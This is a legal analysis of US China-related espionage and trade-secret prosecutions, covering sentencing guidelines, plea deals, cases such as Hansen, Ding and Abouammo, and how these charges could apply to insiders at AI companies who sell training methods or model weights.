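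Under the 2025 sentencing guidelines, delivering SECRET documents to a Chinese officer in violation of Section 794 starts at offense level 37, or level 42 if the information was top secret. A defendant with no criminal record can usually get a two-level reduction. Accepting responsibility, which normally means pleading guilty, takes off two more levels, and prosecutors can request one further level off if the plea came early enough to save them from preparing for trial.

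| Outcome | Offense level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Section 794, secret information, convicted at trial | 37 − 2 = 35 | 168–210 months |
| Section 794, secret information, early plea | 35 − 3 = 32 | 121–151 months |
| Section 794, top secret information, convicted at trial | 42 − 2 = 40 | 292–365 months |
| Section 794, top secret information, early plea | 40 − 3 = 37 | 210–262 months |
| Section 951, plea to one count | No specific guideline | 0–120 months |

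In the secret-information example, pleading guilty to espionage shortens the sentence by about four to five years. Pleading guilty to one count of acting as an unregistered agent under Section 951 can shorten it much more. The maximum for that count is ten years, a month below the bottom of the range for the espionage plea, and a judge can impose far less. Other adjustments, such as a possible increase of two offense levels for abusing a position of trust, could change these figures.

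Ron Hansen's case is a rough check on the calculation. The two-level reduction for a clean record did not exist when he pleaded guilty in 2019, so an early plea involving SECRET information would have brought him to level 34, or 151 to 188 months. The 180 months in his plea agreement are within that range.

A defendant also has to consider the chance of winning at trial. A plea means less prison time on average when the likely sentence after trial, multiplied by the chance of conviction, is longer than the sentence on a plea. The middle of the trial range for secret information is 189 months. Against that sentence, a plea to espionage at 136 months, the middle of its range, means less prison time on average if the chance of conviction is above 72 percent. For a Section 951 plea with the maximum sentence of 120 months, the threshold is 63 percent.

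If the defendant expects only the two years that Pauken received, pleading guilty means less time in prison on average whenever the chance of conviction at trial is above 13 percent. Even someone with an 85 percent chance of acquittal would then do better on average by pleading guilty. The calculation assumes that an acquittal would leave no other charges. Many defendants would plead guilty at still lower odds of conviction, because they would accept more prison time on average to avoid risking the longest sentence.

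But prosecutors do not always have a serious espionage charge to drop. Of the six people in the recruitment group who pleaded guilty, only Hansen admitted violating Section 794. Yeo was arrested before he could ask an Army officer for classified information, and Pauken did not have a security clearance. For them, Section 951 may simply have been the charge that fit. If so, their alternative to pleading guilty was a trial on the same charge, with the same ten-year maximum, and the plea gained them less than the table suggests.

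Cooperation can lower the sentence further. Prosecutors told the court that Pauken's cooperation could have this effect. Deseret News reports that Judge Dee Benson cited Hansen's cooperation when he cut the agreed 15-year sentence by a third.

### What a plea agreement contains

A defendant who pleads guilty has to admit facts that support every element of the offense. Yeo did this for Section 951 in a six-page statement. He established foreign direction by describing his assignments and admitting that his contacts were open about working for the Chinese government. He met one of them about 25 times. He once refused to sign a contract with China's army, but kept working for the man who had offered it. He also admitted living in the Washington area for about six months in 2019 while looking for people to write reports, which placed his conduct in the United States. He admitted that he never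 notified the Attorney General and that he carried out his assignments "with a full appreciation of what he was doing".

These facts are partly a product of bargaining. Yeo's statement says it does not include everything the two sides knew. According to NOTUS, Pauken's lawyer, Charles Burnham, stressed that his client had not sought classified information, although the government had originally alleged that he had. Once the two sides agree on a version, the defendant usually has to stick to it. Shenghua Wen, who agreed to plead guilty to a Section 951 count and an export conspiracy, promised not to contest the agreed facts, according to his plea agreement with the Justice Department (2025). Such a promise makes it harder for a defendant to play down his conduct at sentencing.

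A former intelligence officer may also have to agree to a specific sentence, as Hansen did in his deal with the Justice Department. The sentence was subject to the judge's approval. Hansen could withdraw his plea if the judge wanted to impose a different sentence, and prosecutors could ask to cancel the deal if the judge wanted a shorter one. They evidently let the deal stand when Judge Benson chose ten years.

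Prosecutors dropped the remaining counts and promised not to charge Hansen with other offenses the Utah office already knew about from the investigation. The promise did not bind prosecutors elsewhere. Hansen gave up most of his rights to appeal and to seek more evidence from the government, except evidence the Constitution required it to disclose.

Several terms limited what he could say or earn after his conviction:

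- He had to submit any book, article, film or interview material about his government work or the case to an intelligence agency for review before publication.
- He had to tell his former agency, the DIA, before speaking to the media, so that officials could monitor the conversation.
- He assigned any profits from telling his story to the United States.
- He could have no contact with a foreign government or its agents, and had to report any benefit they gave him or his family.

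He also forfeited property connected to the offense, including 27 listed items that were mostly phones, computers and storage devices. The government reserved the right to impose special prison conditions, which can restrict an inmate's communications to protect classified information. He was a retired official, and the agreement also referred to a law under which people convicted of espionage can lose their federal pensions.

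Hansen's agreement did not require him to cooperate with investigators or take a polygraph (lie-detector) test. Other espionage agreements have required both. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, agreed to debriefings and polygraph tests in a 2001 deal that spared him the death penalty. Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to give defense information to China, promised to cooperate with the US government for the rest of his life. Prosecutors can enforce such terms if a defendant hides something in an interview.

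Hansen's agreement included a warning that a defendant who is not a US citizen may be deported and refused readmission. Deportation can be the most important consequence for a foreign student or engineer with a short sentence and a family in the United States. Yeo returned to Singapore after his sentence and was promptly detained by the authorities there.

### Whether pleas are too easy to obtain

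Critics object that long potential sentences pressure people to give up a valid defense. In his 2014 essay "Why Innocent People Plead Guilty", Judge Jed Rakoff wrote of the "virtual extinction" of jury trials. Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025) reply in *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated* that in most white-collar cases, the penalty for going to trial and losing is much smaller than critics suppose.

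Recent trade-secret cases give that reply some support. Ding and Xiaoqing Zheng were both convicted at trial and received shorter sentences than Chenguang Gong, who pleaded guilty. But the argument does not carry over easily to the Espionage Act, where the guideline ranges are so high that even the ordinary credit for a plea takes years off a sentence. A defendant who honestly thought his client was a consultancy could have a good defense and still decide that a trial was too risky.

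As a safeguard, judges question the defendant, often under oath, and check that the admitted facts amount to a crime, but they mostly have to rely on facts both sides have agreed to present. A defendant who pleads early may also know little about the weaknesses in the government's case. Pauken pleaded guilty before he was indicted, and so before CIPA's procedures for sharing and challenging classified evidence would normally begin.

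Pauken is still a poor example of an innocent man pressured into pleading guilty, because he admitted working for people he knew served the Chinese government. His father told NOTUS that Pauken was a "very naive person" who had been drawn into something bigger than he understood, but naivety about the consequences is no defense to a Section 951 charge.

A second objection is that pleas leave the law untested. Burnham said after the sentencing that Pauken did not plan to appeal, according to CBS News' *U.S. journalist Thomas Pauken II gets 2 year sentence*, so no higher court is likely to consider how the law applied to his sales of reports. But a few contested cases can settle questions for other defendants. Rafiekian, Ji, Zheng, Xu and Mallory all went to trial, and the appeals courts used their cases to explain foreign direction, foreign benefit and the standard of knowledge.

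This is a good answer on those issues but not on the commercial exception to Section 951. A recruit with better evidence of an ordinary business relationship than Ji had would let an appeals court decide how far the exception protects someone who sells reports to a fake consultancy. But that recruit would also have a strong incentive to plead guilty in return for a short sentence.

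## The spread of sentences

The table ranks 14 defendants in China-related cases by the length of their prison terms. Ron Hansen pleaded guilty and received ten years, while Linwei Ding was convicted at trial of seven counts of theft and received less than one year.

| Defendant | Role | Offense | Plea or trial | Information supplied | Money received | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory | Target | Conspiracy to deliver defense information; false statement | Trial | Classified papers, one about people who had secretly worked for the DIA | $16,500 found in cash | 240 |
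| Xu | Handler | Conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets | Trial | None; sought aviation secrets | None; paid others | 240 |
| Wei | Target | Espionage, conspiracy and export offenses | Trial | About 60 ship manuals; ship locations and defects | More than $12,000 | 200 |
| Hansen | Target | Attempted espionage | Plea | SECRET documents that never reached China | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, for earlier information | 120 |
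| Ji | Go-between | Acting as an unregistered agent; conspiracy; false statement | Trial | Background reports on nine people | At least $1,000 | 96 |
| Shriver | Target | Conspiracy under Section 793 | Plea | No secrets | More than $70,000 | 48 |
| Rogers | Target | False statement | Trial | Restricted Federal Reserve information | About $450,000 from a Chinese university | 38 |
| Lai | Go-between | Acting as an unregistered agent; conspiracy | Plea | Helped pay and recruit sources | Not stated | 30 |
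| Chen | Go-between | Acting as an unregistered agent; conspiracy | Plea | Photographs and details of bases and service members | Not stated | 30 |
| Zhao | Target | Bribery and conspiracy | Plea | Exercise plans, radar-site plans, photographs | At least $14,866 | 27 |
| Pauken | Go-between | Acting as an unregistered agent | Plea | Nonpublic reports | At least $100,000 | 24 |
| Yeo | Go-between | Acting as an unregistered agent | Plea | Résumés and other people's reports | Not stated | 14 |
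| Ding | Employee with no known handler | Seven thefts of trade secrets | Trial | None shown to have reached a state body | None shown from a state body | 12, less a day |
| Tang | Target | Conspiracy to act as an unregistered agent | Plea | Information on dozens of dissidents | Not stated | 0 (probation) |

Liren Lai pleaded guilty in December 2025 and Yuance Chen in February 2026, according to IANS's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026). EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) reports that Chen photographed a Navy base, filmed recruits at a Navy recruiting station and compiled biographical details of service members who might make good sources. In May 2025, a month before their arrest, Lai was told to help with a second payment, of about $20,000.

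### Maximums and guidelines

The offense explains more of the spread than anything else in the table. Only Mallory, Wei and Hansen were convicted under Section 794, and of the other defendants, only Xu received more than 96 months.

Pauken received only a fifth of his statutory maximum, while Xu's 20 years exceeded the 15-year maximum for any one of his counts, so the judge must have made some of the terms run one after another. The guidelines have more influence on most sentences. These are their starting points for a first offender, under the 2025 edition, before any increases or reductions:

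| Offense | Starting level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Section 794, top secret information | 42 | 360 to life |
| Section 794, any other information | 37 | 210–262 |
| Section 793, gathering defense information | 35 if top secret, otherwise 30 | 168–210 or 97–121, capped at 120 |
| Section 793, passing or keeping it, in most cases | 29 if top secret, otherwise 24 | 87–108 or 51–63 |
| Bribery of a public official | 14 | 15–21 |
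| Theft of trade secrets | 6, plus an increase for the loss | 0–6 if there is no loss |
| Section 951 | None | None |

The sentencing guideline for Section 794 distinguishes only between top secret information and everything else. Wei's manuals, which were apparently unclassified, therefore gave him the same starting offense level as the SECRET documents Hansen tried to deliver. The argument that the manuals were obsolete could not lower that level and could help only by persuading Judge Huff to go below 168 to 210 months, the usual range for a first offender convicted at trial. Her sentence of 200 months suggests that the argument had little effect.

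Mallory's 20-year sentence may have been below the guidelines range. It was ten years below the bottom of the range if Judge Ellis started from offense level 42 because of the top-secret marking Mallory said he had blacked out.

The same sentencing guideline covers economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft, but it adds four offense levels if the defendant intended to benefit a foreign state, and raises the total to at least 14. Prosecutors can ask for this increase even if they charged only theft under Section 1832, because a judge at sentencing generally needs to find a fact only more likely than not. Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty only to theft, but the U.S. Department of Justice told the judge that his theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. He received a 46-month sentence.

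### Sentencing unregistered agents

Section 951 has no sentencing guideline, so the judge must look for one that covers a similar offense. If none is close enough, the judge relies on the general factors set by Congress, such as the seriousness of the offense, the defendant's history and the need to deter others. A conviction for a second offense can provide a starting point for the sentence. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was convicted of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia and of fraud-related offenses. The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2022) discussed the Section 951 count separately from the fraud conspiracy and placed the calculation of loss or gain under the fraud.

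Sentences vary a good deal. Yeo received 14 months and Ji 96, although both had looked for people who might interest Chinese intelligence. Unlike Yeo, Ji went to trial. He had also tried to gain access to secrets himself, and the jury convicted him of lying to the Army as well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*, he stated in his application to enlist that he had had no contact with a foreign government in the past seven years. He later told the undercover agent that his military identification would let him photograph aircraft carriers, and that he wanted a cybersecurity job at a federal agency to get into its databases. A judge could reasonably see him as more dangerous than his nine background reports suggest.

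Yuanjun Tang's case shows how much a sentence can depend on proof of harm. Tang, a 69-year-old veteran of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, informed on fellow dissidents in New York for at least five years and let his handler into an online chat with 140 members. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US* that four people who believed they were victims spoke at Tang's sentencing in November. Several thought that relatives in China had died suspiciously after their activities became known, and one man believed that a stabbing he survived was not random.

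Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years. Judge John Koeltl gave Tang three years of probation, saying it could not be proven that his actions had caused the alleged harm. Tang's lawyer said Tang had been desperate to visit his ailing parents and did not know the man offering to help was a spy until Tang reached China. This may explain how the arrangement began, but Tang kept informing for years afterwards.

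Tang's sentence is hard to reconcile with Pauken's two years. Tang gave a foreign government information about private people who had good reason to fear it, and prosecutors said he had frightened a whole community. That harm does not depend on proving who carried out a stabbing. Koeltl may have given more weight to Tang's age and family circumstances than the public account of his remarks shows.

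### Money received

The length of the sentences did not closely follow the size of the payments. Wei was paid about $12,000 and sentenced to 200 months in prison, while Pauken was paid at least $100,000 and sentenced to 24 months. Shriver received more than five times as much as Wei without supplying any secrets, mainly because his handlers were paying for access they hoped he would get.

Under the espionage guideline, a defendant's earnings don't affect the offense level. They do under the bribery guideline, but Zhao's payments were too small to raise his level much. A judge can still impose a harsher sentence because of greed, and prosecutors often encourage this. John Eisenberg, the head of the National Security Division, said after Pauken's sentencing that Pauken had "betrayed his country for money", ABC News reported. The difference in charge probably better explains why Pauken received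 so much less time than Wei.

### Linwei Ding's sentencing

After Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, the parties at sentencing mainly disputed how much Google had lost. The guideline uses the greater of the actual loss and the loss the defendant intended, so a thief who never profits can still face a long sentence. An intended loss above $150 million, for example, adds 26 levels, which would give a first offender a range of 121 to 151 months.

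Ding's lawyers argued for a range of zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They said Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause any. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. To counter the government's theory of intended loss, they cited Chhabria's findings that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground.

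On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term was nearly twice the top of the range Ding's lawyers proposed, but far below what a large loss figure would have supported. The best evidence of Chhabria's reasoning is his ruling 12 days earlier, in which he called the theft "feeble". The acquittal itself probably also helped Ding. Since November 2024, the sentencing guidelines have generally excluded conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court, which would make it hard to apply the increase for benefiting a foreign state.

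Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution. This does not necessarily mean that he rejected the argument about loss, because restitution can cover what a victim spent on helping the investigation and prosecution, and the guideline excludes those costs from the loss. Reports of the fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

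Ding could have left prison sooner with a sentence of a year and a day, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year. But he is a Chinese citizen, and under immigration law a theft offense with a sentence of at least a year counts as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to fight. Judges sometimes impose a day less than a year for this reason, and Chhabria may have done so here.

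Another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets from the company's self-driving car program. He was sentenced to 18 months and ordered to pay a $95,000 fine and more than $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His case did not involve a foreign state. Once the economic espionage counts were gone, Ding's business plans in China evidently did not earn him a longer sentence than an ordinary commercial thief. However, the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, MLex reported.

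### What prosecutors asked for

| Defendant | Months requested | Months imposed | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | 264 | 200 | 76% |
| Zhao | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Pauken | 33 (reported) | 24 | 73% |
| Rogers | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| Tang | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Four of the five judges imposed between about three-fifths and three-quarters of the sentence prosecutors requested. Prosecutors may ask for more than they expect to get, so these fractions don't establish a standard reduction. They fell furthest short in the two cases where they requested the maximum. Judges are more likely to accept a sentence that both sides have agreed on, as with Shriver's 48 months. The exception is Hansen, who received five years less than he had agreed to.

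Rogers received 38 months even though the jury acquitted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. His sentence was longer than those of Lai and Chen, who admitted working for the MSS. After the sentencing, officials talked mostly about his dealings with Hummin Lee. In *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2026), FBI official Daniel Wierzbicki accused Rogers of sending nonpublic information to people affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party.

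This can be reasonably defended, even though it looks like punishment for the crime that prosecutors failed to prove. To convict Rogers of lying when he denied sharing restricted information, the jury had to find that he had shared some. Judge Friedrich could therefore treat the disclosures as part of the lie without deciding that Rogers had conspired to benefit China. She could also consider the prosecutors' claim that he had lied again when he testified at trial. Defendants who plead guilty avoid that risk because they don't testify at a trial.

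### The effect of going to trial

The six defendants in the main table who went to trial received an average of 138 months, and the eight who pleaded guilty received an average of 37. The sample is too small to show that going to trial caused this nearly fourfold difference. The trial group includes an MSS officer and a former CIA officer who sold information about people he had once handled, while the plea group includes several go-betweens who may never have handled secret information. Cooperation also complicates the comparison, because defendants who help investigators usually plead guilty.

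Comparing people convicted of the same offense removes some of these differences. Under Section 794, Mallory received 240 months and Wei 200 after trial, while Hansen received 120 after pleading guilty. But Hansen also cooperated, and he was arrested before the SECRET documents left the country. Under Section 951, only Ji went to trial, so his long sentence may reflect his efforts to gain access to secrets as much as his refusal to plead guilty.

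This comparison can also understate the value of a plea because it leaves out the benefit of pleading guilty to a milder charge. A comparison across all the offenses includes that benefit but mixes it with differences in conduct. To separate the two, researchers would need to know what charge prosecutors could have proved against each person who pleaded guilty, but plea negotiations usually stay private.

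## Applying the charges at technology and AI firms

Few employees of technology companies handle defense secrets, but many can look up or copy information that a foreign government would pay for. The closest precedent for prosecuting one of them is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, who took cash and a luxury watch from an aide to a Saudi prince while working at Twitter. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him under Section 951, the unregistered-agent law. The Supreme Court overturned one of his other convictions in June 2026 but left the Section 951 conviction in place.

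### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

Twitter hired Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Bress's 2024 opinion for the Ninth Circuit, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). In June 2014 Abouammo arranged an office tour for Saudi visitors and met Bader Binasaker, a close associate of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker first made an ordinary business request, asking Twitter to verify the prince's account. In December they met in London, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000.

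They also talked in London about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker then emailed a file on it. Between that meeting and February 2015, Abouammo repeatedly used an internal Twitter tool to open the account, and several times viewed the owner's email address and phone number. In February Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Binasaker sent the same amount in July 2015 and again in January 2016. By then Abouammo had left Twitter and become a freelance social media consultant.

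FBI agents visited Abouammo's home in Seattle in October 2018. He admitted looking at the account but denied passing anything on. He told them the watch was worth about $500 and that he had earned $100,000 as a consultant. When they asked for paperwork, he went upstairs to find an invoice, and about half an hour later he emailed them a bill for a year of social media consulting. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited downstairs.

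Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, so they had no direct evidence that Abouammo had sent Binasaker the users' details. Prosecutors relied on the order of events. Twitter's records showed that the lookups began shortly after the London meeting, and the first payment arrived in a month when Abouammo had looked up both @mujtahidd and a second account that interested Binasaker. The jury convicted him on six counts and acquitted him on five counts of fraud.

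Two of the six counts involved "honest services" fraud, which covers an employee who takes bribes to betray an employer. Prosecutors can use this charge at private companies roughly as they used bribery against Wenheng Zhao, the sailor. It doesn't require the involvement of a foreign state or any particular kind of secret.

On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker was not a "foreign official" because he held no government post. Bress ruled that Section 951 covers direction by a foreign government as well as by an official, and that Binasaker was plainly acting for the kingdom. Binasaker used an email address belonging to the prince's private office and gave his occupation as "government" on a visa application for a royal visit to Camp David. The ruling will help prosecutors when a foreign state works through a foundation or think tank whose staff have no official rank.

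The Abouammo case will help prosecutors much less when the contact has used a cover identity. Binasaker gave his real name, and Abouammo told colleagues that he was working with the Saudi king's team. The judge instructed jurors to convict only if Abouammo knew he was acting as an agent of the Saudi government or one of its officials. Abouammo could hardly deny knowing this, but someone recruited by a fake consultancy could.

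### The sentence and the Supreme Court's ruling

Prosecutors asked for just over seven years in prison for Abouammo, according to Dawn's *Ex-Twitter worker gets 3.5-year US prison term for spying for Saudi Arabia*. Judge Edward Chen imposed 42 months and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. In a separate ruling, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence because Chen had misapplied the sentencing guidelines. Chen had said that 42 months was also right for the Section 951 count, which has no guideline, but the appeals court suspected that the mistake had influenced that figure too. Chen then resentenced him to time served and two years of supervised release, according to *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand* (Collins, 2026).

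In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court considered only the count involving the fake invoice. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for all nine justices that the law against falsifying records prohibits a single act, making the false document. Abouammo had done that at home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried that count in Washington state, even though the investigators he meant to mislead worked in California.

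The June 11 decision left the Section 951 and fraud convictions in place, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Prosecutors might in principle charge Abouammo over the invoice again in Seattle. But the usual five-year limit on such a charge has passed, and he left prison in June 2025, so they would gain little by trying.

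### An invented example with four reports

In this invented example, a researcher in California works for a company that trains large AI models. A consultancy in Singapore finds her online and offers to pay for reports for an unnamed client, whom it describes as an investor. The client is an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Over eight months she writes four reports, and her fee rises from $400 to $20,000.

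| Report | Charges it could support | What prosecutors must prove | If she believed the client was an investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of published papers | Section 951 | She knowingly agreed to work under a foreign government's direction | No offense |
| Informal views on rival companies | Section 951 | The same | No offense, unless she passed on a trade secret |
| Unpublished training methods | Sections 951, 1831 and 1832; honest-services fraud | For Section 1832, that the methods were trade secrets and that she meant someone other than the owner to gain and knew the owner would be harmed; for Section 1831, intent or knowledge that a foreign state would benefit | Sections 951 and 1831 fail; Section 1832 and fraud may succeed |
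| Copied files | The same | The same, for each act of copying or sending | The same |

The first report is a crime only if she knows whom she is working for. The officer's accounts may prove that he chose the subject, but she could not tell from a request to summarize published papers that he was a spy. She might still be in trouble if she had guessed, because federal judges often let jurors treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. Jurors could see forgetting to look up the client as mere carelessness, but she would find it much harder to explain telling the consultancy that she would rather not know the client's name.

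The second report may look just as innocent, because real investors pay specialists for their opinions of an industry. Her opinion of a rival's prospects is not a trade secret, but unreleased test results that a friend at the rival shared with her in confidence might be. The client's questions could be better evidence than her answers. An investor might ask which company will release its next model first, but would have little reason to ask which of her colleagues are in debt.

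By this point she may have broken her employer's rules on outside work, which is not a crime in itself. Linwei Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, made a similar point when his trial opened. She told the jury, "You can be a bad employee," and accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's rules into criminal laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The argument failed for Ding, who had copied more than 1,000 files, but it would be a good defense for someone who had only given her opinions.

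The third report can make her guilty even if she sincerely believes the investor is genuine. A trade secret can be a method or process she remembers, so it does not matter that she copied nothing. Under Section 1832, the intended beneficiary could be either her or the investor. Prosecutors could also charge honest-services fraud if they could show that the fee was a bribe to betray her employer.

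Her best defense to the Section 1832 charge may be that she expected no harm to her company because an investor would use the information only to decide which shares to buy. Prosecutors would answer that investors often back several competing companies and that she knew what the method was worth to a competitor. They would also have to separate the company's secrets from her general skill. She can take her knowledge of how to train a large model well to another job, but the exact mixture of training data that her employer found through months of experiments is more likely to be a trade secret.

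Suppose she copies the files for the fourth report on a Monday, still believing in the investor. On Wednesday she finds the consultancy's name in a Justice Department notice about false recruiters working for Chinese intelligence. She sends the files on Friday anyway. Monday's copying would not support a charge of economic espionage under Section 1831, for the same timing reason that defeated those charges against Ding. But Section 1831 also prohibits sending a trade secret without permission, and by Friday she knew who would benefit. Prosecutors would need to charge the sending and tell the jury clearly that it was a separate crime, which Ding's prosecutors failed to do with his later download.

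If she also accepted the officer's next assignment, prosecutors would have a good case under Section 951 for the work that followed. The first three reports would not become crimes under Section 951 or Section 1831 just because she later learned the truth. They would still help show how the relationship developed and why she should have believed what she discovered on Wednesday.

### Model weights and the Espionage Act

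None of the four reports would normally violate the Espionage Act, and neither would stealing a commercial model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission, so the weights may be the most valuable thing an insider could take. But a company guards them for commercial reasons, and the Act protects only defense information that the government has tried to keep secret.

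Prosecutors could argue that the most capable models are national defense information. The Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly in *Gorin*, and a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them has obvious military uses. This might establish a connection with defense, but it would not show that the government, rather than the company, was keeping the model secret. The argument would be much stronger for a version adapted to a classified military system, or for the results of a classified test of a model's abilities. Someone who stole either could face the same charges as someone who stole plans for a Navy radar.

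Prosecutors don't always charge espionage, even when a case involves defense work. Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, some of them about technology that lets US fighter planes detect and evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He pleaded guilty only to trade secret theft, so the court didn't have to decide whether each file was national defense information.

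Section 1832 fits most thefts of weights well. A company that sells access to a model while keeping its weights on restricted servers has a secret with clear commercial value. A company that publishes the weights gives up that secret, but not necessarily the secret of how it trained the model. Training methods are more likely than weights to lose trade secret status through someone else's work, because AI researchers publish a great deal and often arrive at the same idea independently. If a competitor had published the method a week before the researcher described it to her client, it would no longer have been a trade secret, and prosecutors would have had to charge an attempt or a conspiracy.

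### Export controls

An export-control charge would appeal to prosecutors in a case like the researcher's because it depends on where the information went rather than on whom she thought she was helping. They would have to prove that the information required a license and that she knowingly broke the law by sending it. Export rules cover much of the technology for making advanced chips, but it has been less certain whether they cover AI models.

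In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the first specific control on model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not send the weights of the most powerful closed models to China or Russia, and elsewhere only certain companies could store them, under strict security conditions. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public and closed models weaker than the best public ones, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The second exemption would cover more models as public ones improved, so a stolen model that needed a license one year might not need one the next.

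The department told its enforcement staff in May 2025 not to apply the rule but did not formally repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the department should have submitted this decision to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the rule was still legally in force and that the government has five years to pursue violations. A criminal case would still be awkward, because a defendant could say that she did not knowingly break a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce.

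On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two departures from earlier practice. The department treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it treated using a model over the internet as an export. Its published advice since 2009 had been that remote use of software generally was not an export. The department withdrew the controls on June 30 after a security review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

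The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Among other changes, the rule requires licenses for some data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule about chips and servers and does not mention model weights. For now, Section 1832 is therefore a safer basis than the export laws for charging a theft of weights.

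### What a firm can do in advance

A prosecutor who charges trade secret theft depends on evidence that the company created before anyone suspected a crime. At Ding's trial, jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were trade secrets he had stolen, Bloomberg Government reported. A company that stamps "confidential" on everything will find it harder to convince a jury that the label meant something. Companies do better to identify their most valuable files, mark those, and limit access to people who need them.

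Training methods need extra care because they may exist only in conversations and in researchers' heads. If the company never wrote a method down, it may struggle to prove what the secret was before an employee sold it. A dated internal memo with a short list of permitted readers would solve much of that problem. The company should also record when it publishes research, so it can show which details it held back. Researchers work faster when they can read one another's results, so a company may reasonably leave most of its work open internally and restrict only the weights and a few methods.

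Access logs should show who opened or copied each file, when, and on which device. The exact date can establish whether the theft came before or after the employee took an interest in a foreign state. Companies also need to keep logs longer than most engineers would expect. Abouammo's first lookups were in December 2014, but he wasn't tried until the summer of 2022.

The logs may also have to show where the employee was. Kevin Mallory escaped two convictions because prosecutors could not prove where he was when he pressed "send", and the Supreme Court's ruling on Abouammo's invoice has made location matter in more cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Confines §1519 Venue for Document Falsification Charges* (2026) recommends preserving metadata, device locations and records from virtual private networks, which remote employees use to connect to a company's systems. The law firm expects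 defendants to make the same argument about location against charges of making false statements and some kinds of money laundering.

Company rules on outside work are useful even though breaking them is not a crime. Twitter required employees to protect user data, disclose conflicts of interest and report gifts from people who had business with the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* cites these policies in describing the evidence against Abouammo. An AI company could require employees to disclose any client who pays them for advice about the industry. An honest researcher would have a reason to ask her consultancy who the investor was, and the company could check the answer. If a researcher omitted a client, prosecutors could use the omission as evidence of concealment.

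Companies should also save recruiters' messages before they disappear. The first contact often comes through a networking site or work email, and the company may be able to preserve it even if the conversation later moves to an encrypted app. Employees who report an approach should keep the original messages and profile, not just describe them from memory. This helps an innocent employee as much as a prosecutor, because the early messages may be the best evidence that the false consultancy fooled her.

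The case of Ali Alzabarah, another Twitter employee, is a good argument for calling the FBI before confronting a suspect. Alzabarah had also met Binasaker and repeatedly accessed the @mujtahidd account. After Twitter questioned him, he and his family left for Saudi Arabia, where he went to work for the prince's foundation. Prosecutors charged him along with Abouammo, but he has never stood trial. If a company goes to the FBI first, agents can plan an arrest or try to reach the handler through the suspect, as they did with the GE engineer David Zheng.

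The FBI may ask the company to leave the suspect's access in place for a while so agents can watch. The company has to weigh a stronger criminal case against the risk of losing more secrets. It can reduce that risk by quietly moving the most valuable files out of the suspect's reach. It should also keep a record of who asked for each search of the suspect's accounts, because a search done for the government can raise constitutional objections that an ordinary internal investigation does not.

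### Suspicion based on national origin

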